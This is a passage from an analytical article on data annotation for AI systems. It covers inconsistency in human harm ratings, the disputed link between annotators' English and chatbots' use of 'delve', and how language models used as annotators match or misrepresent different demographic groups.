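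This could explain why "consistent" annotators also gave higher ratings. People who consider everything on a dangerous topic harmful will give high ratings that vary little within the topic, while people who look for a harmless purpose will give lower, more varied ones. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that unstable judgements are more permissive, but removing the "inconsistent" half of annotators may remove many who paid attention to the purpose of a request.

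### When the request leaves out the asker

Annotators with firm views may still rate inconsistently because they lack information about the speaker or purpose. An annotator who always approves of helping students and objects to helping burglars might rate the same question about locks differently on two days, having imagined a student asking it on one day and a burglar on the other.

The pairs in PluriHarms offer some support for this. One supposedly equivalent pair concerns finding weaknesses in an app. In the first request, somebody asks how a security researcher would find them without exploiting them. In the second, somebody who claims to be studying the subject asks for detailed steps. The requests differ in stated speaker, purpose and level of detail. Annotators' ratings of the two requests differed by more than 30 points in 22% of cases, but the averages were almost identical (48.2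 and 49.3). Some annotators evidently found the first request more suspicious and others the second, as one would expect if they had different ideas about who sends such requests. The third equivalent pair was about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, where it hardly matters who is asking, and only 5% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Another pair of requests, which were not equivalent, asked about objects people use to injure themselves. In one version, the writer added that they wanted to understand the risks in order to avoid them. Ghafouri and colleagues expected this to make the request seem safer and treated the opposite rating as a sign of a non-attitude. But an annotator could reasonably think that someone who mentions avoiding self-injury is more likely to be at risk than someone who asks in general terms. The annotator who gave the "safer" version 45 and the other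 0 may have reasoned this way.

Uncertainty about who is asking does not explain everything. One person gave scores of 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the user's question, and carelessness is the obvious reason. The nuclear reactor requests are also hard to explain this way, since few people with a legitimate reason to disable a reactor's safety systems would ask a chatbot how. The comparison between the pairs is only suggestive, because requests about executives differ from requests about hacking in many ways besides how much the asker matters.

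A fairly simple experiment could distinguish these explanations. Annotators would rate the same requests twice, some with no information about the asker and others with a sentence stating who is asking and why. If the added sentence made ratings much more stable, the missing information probably caused the instability, and developers would need to write fuller requests. If ratings stayed just as unstable, many annotators may have no settled preference, and developers would need to give the ratings less weight.

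Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that having annotators rate 5% of items twice would add only $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend putting at least 20 other items between the two ratings, so that annotators are less likely to remember the first. They also recommend an "unsure" option, which would let annotators report that a request leaves too much open.

### Annotators' English and the word "delve"

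Chatbots use certain words far more often than people do, at least in scientific English. The best-known examples are "delve", "intricate" and "realm". One popular explanation is that companies hired many annotators in countries such as Nigeria and Kenya, where "delve" is more common in formal written English, and these annotators preferred answers that contained it.

Chatbots do overuse words such as "delve", but the cause is much less certain. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) lists several possible causes, including human feedback, the training algorithm, the settings used to generate text and an association between such words and scientific writing. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier studies had pointed to human feedback as a significant contributor, but that conclusive evidence was missing. It offers a method for identifying words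 that feedback may have promoted.

Even good evidence that feedback promoted "delve" would not show that annotators' variety of English was the reason. They might have liked the word because it sounds scholarly, which could appeal to people from Ohio as much as to people from Lagos. A slight preference among annotators would be enough to make a chatbot strongly favor the word. If they chose the version with "delve" 55% of the time, the score gap would be 0.20. With OpenAI's β of 0.02, a fully trained chatbot would choose that version by more than 20,000 to 1. The word's frequency in chatbots' writing is therefore a poor guide to how often annotators use it themselves.

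The survey of InstructGPT labellers does not support the explanation either. None of those who gave their nationality was Nigerian or Kenyan, and the only African nationality reported was Zimbabwean. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because fewer than half of the labellers answered and OpenAI may have used other people for later models. Kenya's large data labelling industry is equally weak evidence for it, since labellers there do many jobs besides comparing chatbot answers.

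Labellers' English could also have reached the model through the answers they wrote. InstructGPT learned from about 13,000 requests with labeller-written answers before it learned from rankings. If those answers used "delve" unusually often, the model could have learned the word by imitation, regardless of which answers labellers preferred when comparing them.

To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to compare a model's vocabulary before and after each stage of training. They would also need to show annotators who speak different varieties of English pairs of answers that differ only in whether they include "delve". If Nigerian annotators preferred the version with "delve" and American annotators did not, the explanation would be more plausible, but researchers would still need evidence that the company had used Nigerian annotators for that model.

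## Language models as annotators

Language models now supply many of the labels that people used to, scoring comments for toxicity, sorting documents and judging other models' answers. Like a crowdworker, a model given only a comment doesn't know who wrote it, why or for whom. It has no life experience to fill these gaps, but its developers trained it on writing and ratings from people who do. Researchers have therefore tried to find out whose labels a model's labels resemble.

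### Volunteers from 87 countries

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of models' answers with those of different groups of people. The volunteers came from LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments without pay to see how their answers compare with other people's. They judged how acceptable 300 actions were, such as "telling a woman what to do", and whether 300 statements were hate speech. In just over a year, 1,096 people from 87 countries gave 16,299 ratings. The researchers averaged the ratings within each demographic group and correlated the averages with several models' answers and with the items' original labels in the datasets Social Chemistry and Dynahate.

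| Volunteers | Acceptability: original labels | Acceptability: GPT-4 | Hate speech: original labels | Hate speech: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Other native languages | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| White | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Black | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models mostly match Western, White, college-educated and younger people, and that datasets resemble their own annotators. The resemblance to annotators is only partial. Social Chemistry's annotators were mostly in their thirties, but its labels matched volunteers in their twenties better (0.74) than those in their thirties (0.66).

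The comparison by race has the same weakness as the one between POPQUORN and Ruddit. White volunteers gave about six hate speech ratings per statement and Black volunteers about one. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.4, close to the alphas for these groups, an average of six has a reliability of 0.8. Two groups with identical views would then have correlations of 0.69 and about 0.49 with the original labels. The actual correlation for Black volunteers was higher, at 0.56. The gap between native and non-native speakers is harder to explain this way. Fewer ratings alone would give non-native speakers a correlation of about 0.55 at worst, compared with 0.70 for native speakers, but their actual correlation was 0.46.

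### Ratings from a model with no stated traits

In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2025) compared models with individual annotators instead of group averages. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two commercial models from 2024, rate POPQUORN's Reddit comments for offensiveness and its work emails for politeness. For each text, they randomly selected three human ratings, for a total of 4,500 ratings of comments and 11,151 of emails.

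The researchers wrote three kinds of prompt. Prompts without traits either contained only a request for a rating or described the annotator as a person of any gender, race, age, occupation and education. Prompts with traits gave these five facts about someone who had rated the text. Placebo prompts gave facts that should make no difference: a height, a star sign, a house number, a favourite colour and whether the person enjoyed food, sleep or friends.

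For the prompts without traits, Schäfer and colleagues measured the distance between the language model's rating and each human rating, then used a mixed-effects model to find which traits were associated with larger distances. In the table, a positive number means the first group's ratings were further from the language model's than the second group's were. The numbers are in points on the five-point scale.

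| Groups compared | Offensiveness: GPT-4o | Offensiveness: Claude | Politeness: GPT-4o | Politeness: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White annotators | +0.22 | +0.19 | +0.14 | +0.15 |
| Asian and White annotators | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Women and men | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| College degree and less than high school | +0.05 | −0.09 | −0.43 | −0.48 |

Both models' ratings were clearly closer to White annotators' ratings than to Black annotators', but they were not clearly closer to White annotators' than to Asian annotators'. Their offensiveness ratings were also closer to those of younger people. Gender and occupation made no significant difference. The large education gap for politeness is based on very little data, because people who had not finished high school gave only 76 of the ratings, which is the work of three or four people at about 22 ratings per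 annotator.

The traits together explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in distance, and Schäfer and colleagues conclude that neither model has one clear default persona. A model could produce the racial gap without a White persona. White annotators gave about three quarters of the ratings, so a model that predicted the average of all ratings would usually be closer to theirs. With or without a White persona, the model would represent Black readers less well.

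### Star signs and house numbers

The researchers also looked for each model's default annotator by checking which stated traits changed its ratings least. With GPT-4o, describing the annotator as non-binary changed offensiveness ratings by an average of 0.29 points, compared with 0.18 for a man and 0.20 for a woman. With Claude, the change in politeness ratings grew with the annotator's stated age, from 0.16 for ages 18 to 24 to 0.26 for over 65. These figures don't measure whether a model's ratings match those of the people described.

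The placebos make the changes look less impressive.

| Information in the prompt | Offensiveness: GPT-4o | Offensiveness: Claude | Politeness: GPT-4o | Politeness: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real annotators' traits | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Irrelevant facts | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

Star signs and house numbers changed offensiveness ratings more than race and gender did. Schäfer and colleagues still consider the effect of real traits more systematic, because no particular placebo stood out. That is reasonable for age, because Claude's ratings rose steadily with it. It is less convincing for race, because GPT-4o's ratings changed by 0.18 for White and 0.22 for Black annotators, but also by 0.21 for the star sign Gemini and 0.29 for Cancer. The researchers ran each experiment once, so nobody knows how much the ratings would have changed if they had repeated the same prompt.

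### Asking a model to answer as somebody else

*Sociodemographic prompting* means telling a model to label text as a person with stated traits would. It is appealing because, if it worked, a project could get the views of older women or Black graduates without recruiting any.

Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, tested the effect of adding an annotator's traits to the prompt, using 17 models and seven datasets. A typical prompt asked how a liberal White woman aged 25 to 34 with a master's degree would rate a text's toxicity. Adding traits raised the accuracy of OPT-IML, one of the two best models, from 27% to 35% on a sentiment dataset but lowered it from 57% to 52% on news about global warming. With some models, it changed more than 80% of the labels on a dataset. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed up to 35% of the labels.

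Some of the improvement can't have come from imitating the annotators. Five datasets had no information about their annotators, so Beck and colleagues borrowed profiles from another dataset. OPT-IML still became more accurate on three of the five. The largest gain, from 58% to 64%, was on the news comments from the Google study of specialised rater pools. The test compared a single answer given without a profile to a majority vote over answers given with five profiles, and a vote can cancel out mistakes whatever the profiles contain.

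In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) first examined how much annotators' traits affect human labels. Six people had labelled each of 6,920 English and Spanish tweets as sexist or not. According to the abstract, annotators' traits account for 8% of the variation, but the paper's own figures do not support this. Its mixed-effects model has a variance of 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for annotators and 0.30 for languages, plus the fixed residual variance of π²/3, or 3.29, used in models of this kind.

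| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 33.72 | 79% |
| Individual annotators | 5.54 | 13% |
| Language | 0.30 | 1% |
| Residual | 3.29 | 8% |

The 8% is the residual, and the calculation gives no share for traits. The text of the tweet clearly mattered most, as Mohammadi and colleagues say.

Their estimates also suggest why a short profile may mislead a model. Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of White annotators of calling a tweet sexist, while annotators living in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of those in Europe. Multiplying the two gives a Black annotator in Africa about 0.3 times the odds of a White annotator in Europe. A prompt that describes the annotator only as "Black" doesn't specify which tendency the model should imitate.

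Adding profiles changed GPT-4o's accuracy from 76% to 75% in English and from 75% to 77% in Spanish, and lowered a large Llama model's accuracy in Spanish from 64% to 58%. But the study scored the models against the majority label, so it would have marked a model wrong when a profile led it to reproduce a minority's view faithfully.

### Comparing the model with the group it is meant to represent

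Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, avoid this problem by comparing each model with the group named in the prompt. They tested 23 open-weight models on POPQUORN's comments and emails and on tweets rated for intimacy. They also compared whole distributions of ratings, because averages can hide disagreement. Four men rated one comment 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but turning one set of ratings into the other means moving ratings by an average of one step. The similarity score divides this distance by the largest possible one, four steps, and subtracts the result from 1:

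similarity = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75

When no traits were stated, all the base models, which are trained only to continue text, matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones. So did most of the instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. These matched White annotators better than Black annotators by an average of 0.047, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one step. Fewer Black annotators rated each text, but when Occhipinti and colleagues equalised the numbers, the order of the groups stayed the same for the instruction-tuned models.

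Stating an annotator's traits helped the base models match every group slightly better, but it made instruction-tuned models worse at matching Black, Asian and female annotators, especially on offensiveness. The table shows why, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | How the group's offensiveness ratings differ from the average | How naming the group changed instruction-tuned models' ratings |
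|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but the models rated comments as more offensive when the prompt named a woman. For Black annotators, the models' ratings moved in the right direction but too far, and similarity fell by 0.074. The models' initial politeness ratings were too low, so raising them usually improved the match, whether or not the group was more generous than average.

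A shorter profile may harm performance less. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of traits with five small open models and found that one to three traits generally worked best. For politeness, four of the five models did best with none. However, the comparison favours partial profiles because a dataset with eight traits has 28 pairs and 56 sets of three but only one full profile. The best of 56 attempts will often beat a single attempt by luck.

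These studies are less independent than they look, because Schäfer, Occhipinti, Kamruzzaman and their colleagues all took their offensiveness and politeness ratings from POPQUORN, where about 30 Black annotators rated the comments. Testing more models on the same ratings can't show that other Black readers would agree with those 30. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) used five datasets with about 220,000 labels and found that the effects of race varied between datasets. Text difficulty and annotators' readiness to take offence explained more of the match between people and models than demographic traits did.

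Better profiles may not solve the problem, since even models trained on annotators' past ratings could not use traits to predict new annotators.

### How one group's reading reaches the next dataset

A model's labels often become training data for another model. Suppose speakers of a dialect use a phrase in a friendly way, and a project hires people who don't speak the dialect to label tweets containing it. If 80% of these outsiders take the phrase for an insult, the majority of five annotators will choose "insult" about 94% of the time, so the gold labels already show less disagreement than there was among the annotators.

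Developers train a model on these labels, and it learns to assign a probability of about 0.94 that a tweet with this phrase is an insult. They then run it on a million new tweets and keep the most likely label for each. Unless other words in a tweet change the prediction, the model labels every use of the phrase an insult. The new labels therefore contain no exceptions from which a second model could learn. If the developers label their test set the same way, the second model will still score very well. The share of insult labels for the phrase has risen from 80% to 94% to 100%, although no person has read any of the new tweets.

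Saving the first model's probabilities instead of its top answer would prevent the last increase but would not restore the dialect speakers' reading. In Okpala and Cheng's experiment, classifiers trained on models' labels flagged African American English too often, which suggests that this kind of inheritance happens in practice.

Beck and colleagues found that most of the models they tested had already been trained on the same kinds of tasks during instruction tuning. A team that uses such a model to produce new sentiment labels may partly be reusing judgements that crowdworkers made years earlier.

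People's interpretations can also pass to models through prompts, without further training. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, describe a system in which several models label text or images using a detailed rulebook. Five people from a pool of ten professional annotators also label each item. If fewer than two of the five chose the system's answer, another step diagnoses the error and rewrites the prompts. This rule allows some disagreement, but an answer that only one annotator gave counts as an error, even if that annotator was the only one who understood the item.

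When a model's labels are checked against people's, it still matters who those people are. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares human and model labels for detecting hate speech on TikTok. Its six human annotators all lived in Germany; five were White and one was Asian. The paper acknowledges that annotators' politics may affect how they interpret comments about immigrants.

### When several models agree

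Accepting only the unanimous answer of three models helps correct for one model's slant only if the others don't share it. Suppose a comment is equally likely to be an insult or a joke, and each model is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the odds that a unanimous answer is right are 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to 1. If all three learned the same reading from the same material and so make the same mistakes, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as for one model.

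The 23 models came from five families, developed by American, French and Chinese organisations, yet on average over the three tasks, every model's labels agreed most with those of college-educated annotators. When human annotators all miss the same joke, a project can recruit someone who knows it, but when three models miss it, adding a fourth with similar training is less likely to help.

### What model annotators do better

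Language models can be useful annotators even if their view isn't neutral, because a project can state the speaker, purpose and audience in the prompt. For the airport tweet, it could ask for one label assuming that a named traveller was writing to his followers, and another assuming that an anonymous sender was writing to the security desk. If the labels match, the missing context probably doesn't matter, but if they differ, the text needs more context or two labels.

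People can do this too, but they may remember their first answer, and each extra question costs money. Ke and colleagues paid $4,078 for 52,500 human labels, or about eight cents each. Schäfer and colleagues spent $54 on GPT-4o for what must have been over 70,000 ratings, less than a tenth of a cent each. A model also receives the same stated assumption with every text, whereas annotators with vague instructions may picture different speakers from one comment to the next.

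Sociodemographic prompts, which describe the annotator, have produced poor results, but this is only indirect evidence against prompts that describe the situation in which somebody wrote the text. Models do respond to such information, though not always sensibly. Naming a dialect made them harsher, while naming an in-group author made them more lenient about slurs. A project would need to try several wordings and include a few irrelevant facts to check that the labels change because of the context and not just because the prompt is different.

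Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, make the stronger claim that models can be better than people at estimating a group's average opinion. They asked models and people what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 comments toxic. At least 50 members of each group had already given their own reactions. One estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own reactions.

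A model can estimate a group's view about as accurately as a few of its members can, because a few people are a poor sample of a group. If 40% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's yes or no has an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 as an estimate of that share, and the average of four women's answers has 0.06. A model that is always wrong by 25 percentage points has a squared error of 0.0625, about the same as the four women. Asking 24 women would reduce the error to 0.01, but asking the model again would not correct its 25-point error. Amin and colleagues warn that a stable but biased estimate could entrench one view.

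They also found that people were better than most models at identifying which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. On Google's DICES conversations, a model's errors grew as the group became smaller or more specific, though the average for a small group is itself less certain. Turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes made its estimates worse. When reasoning, the model tended to shift from predicting people's reactions to deciding whether the comment met a definition of toxicity that it had not been given.

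*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) proposes combining model and human labels. Models label the texts, people with known backgrounds label some of them, and the human labels are used to correct the models' estimate for each group. The method collects more human labels from the groups that models represent worst, so people in those groups do more of the labeling, as the paper acknowledges.
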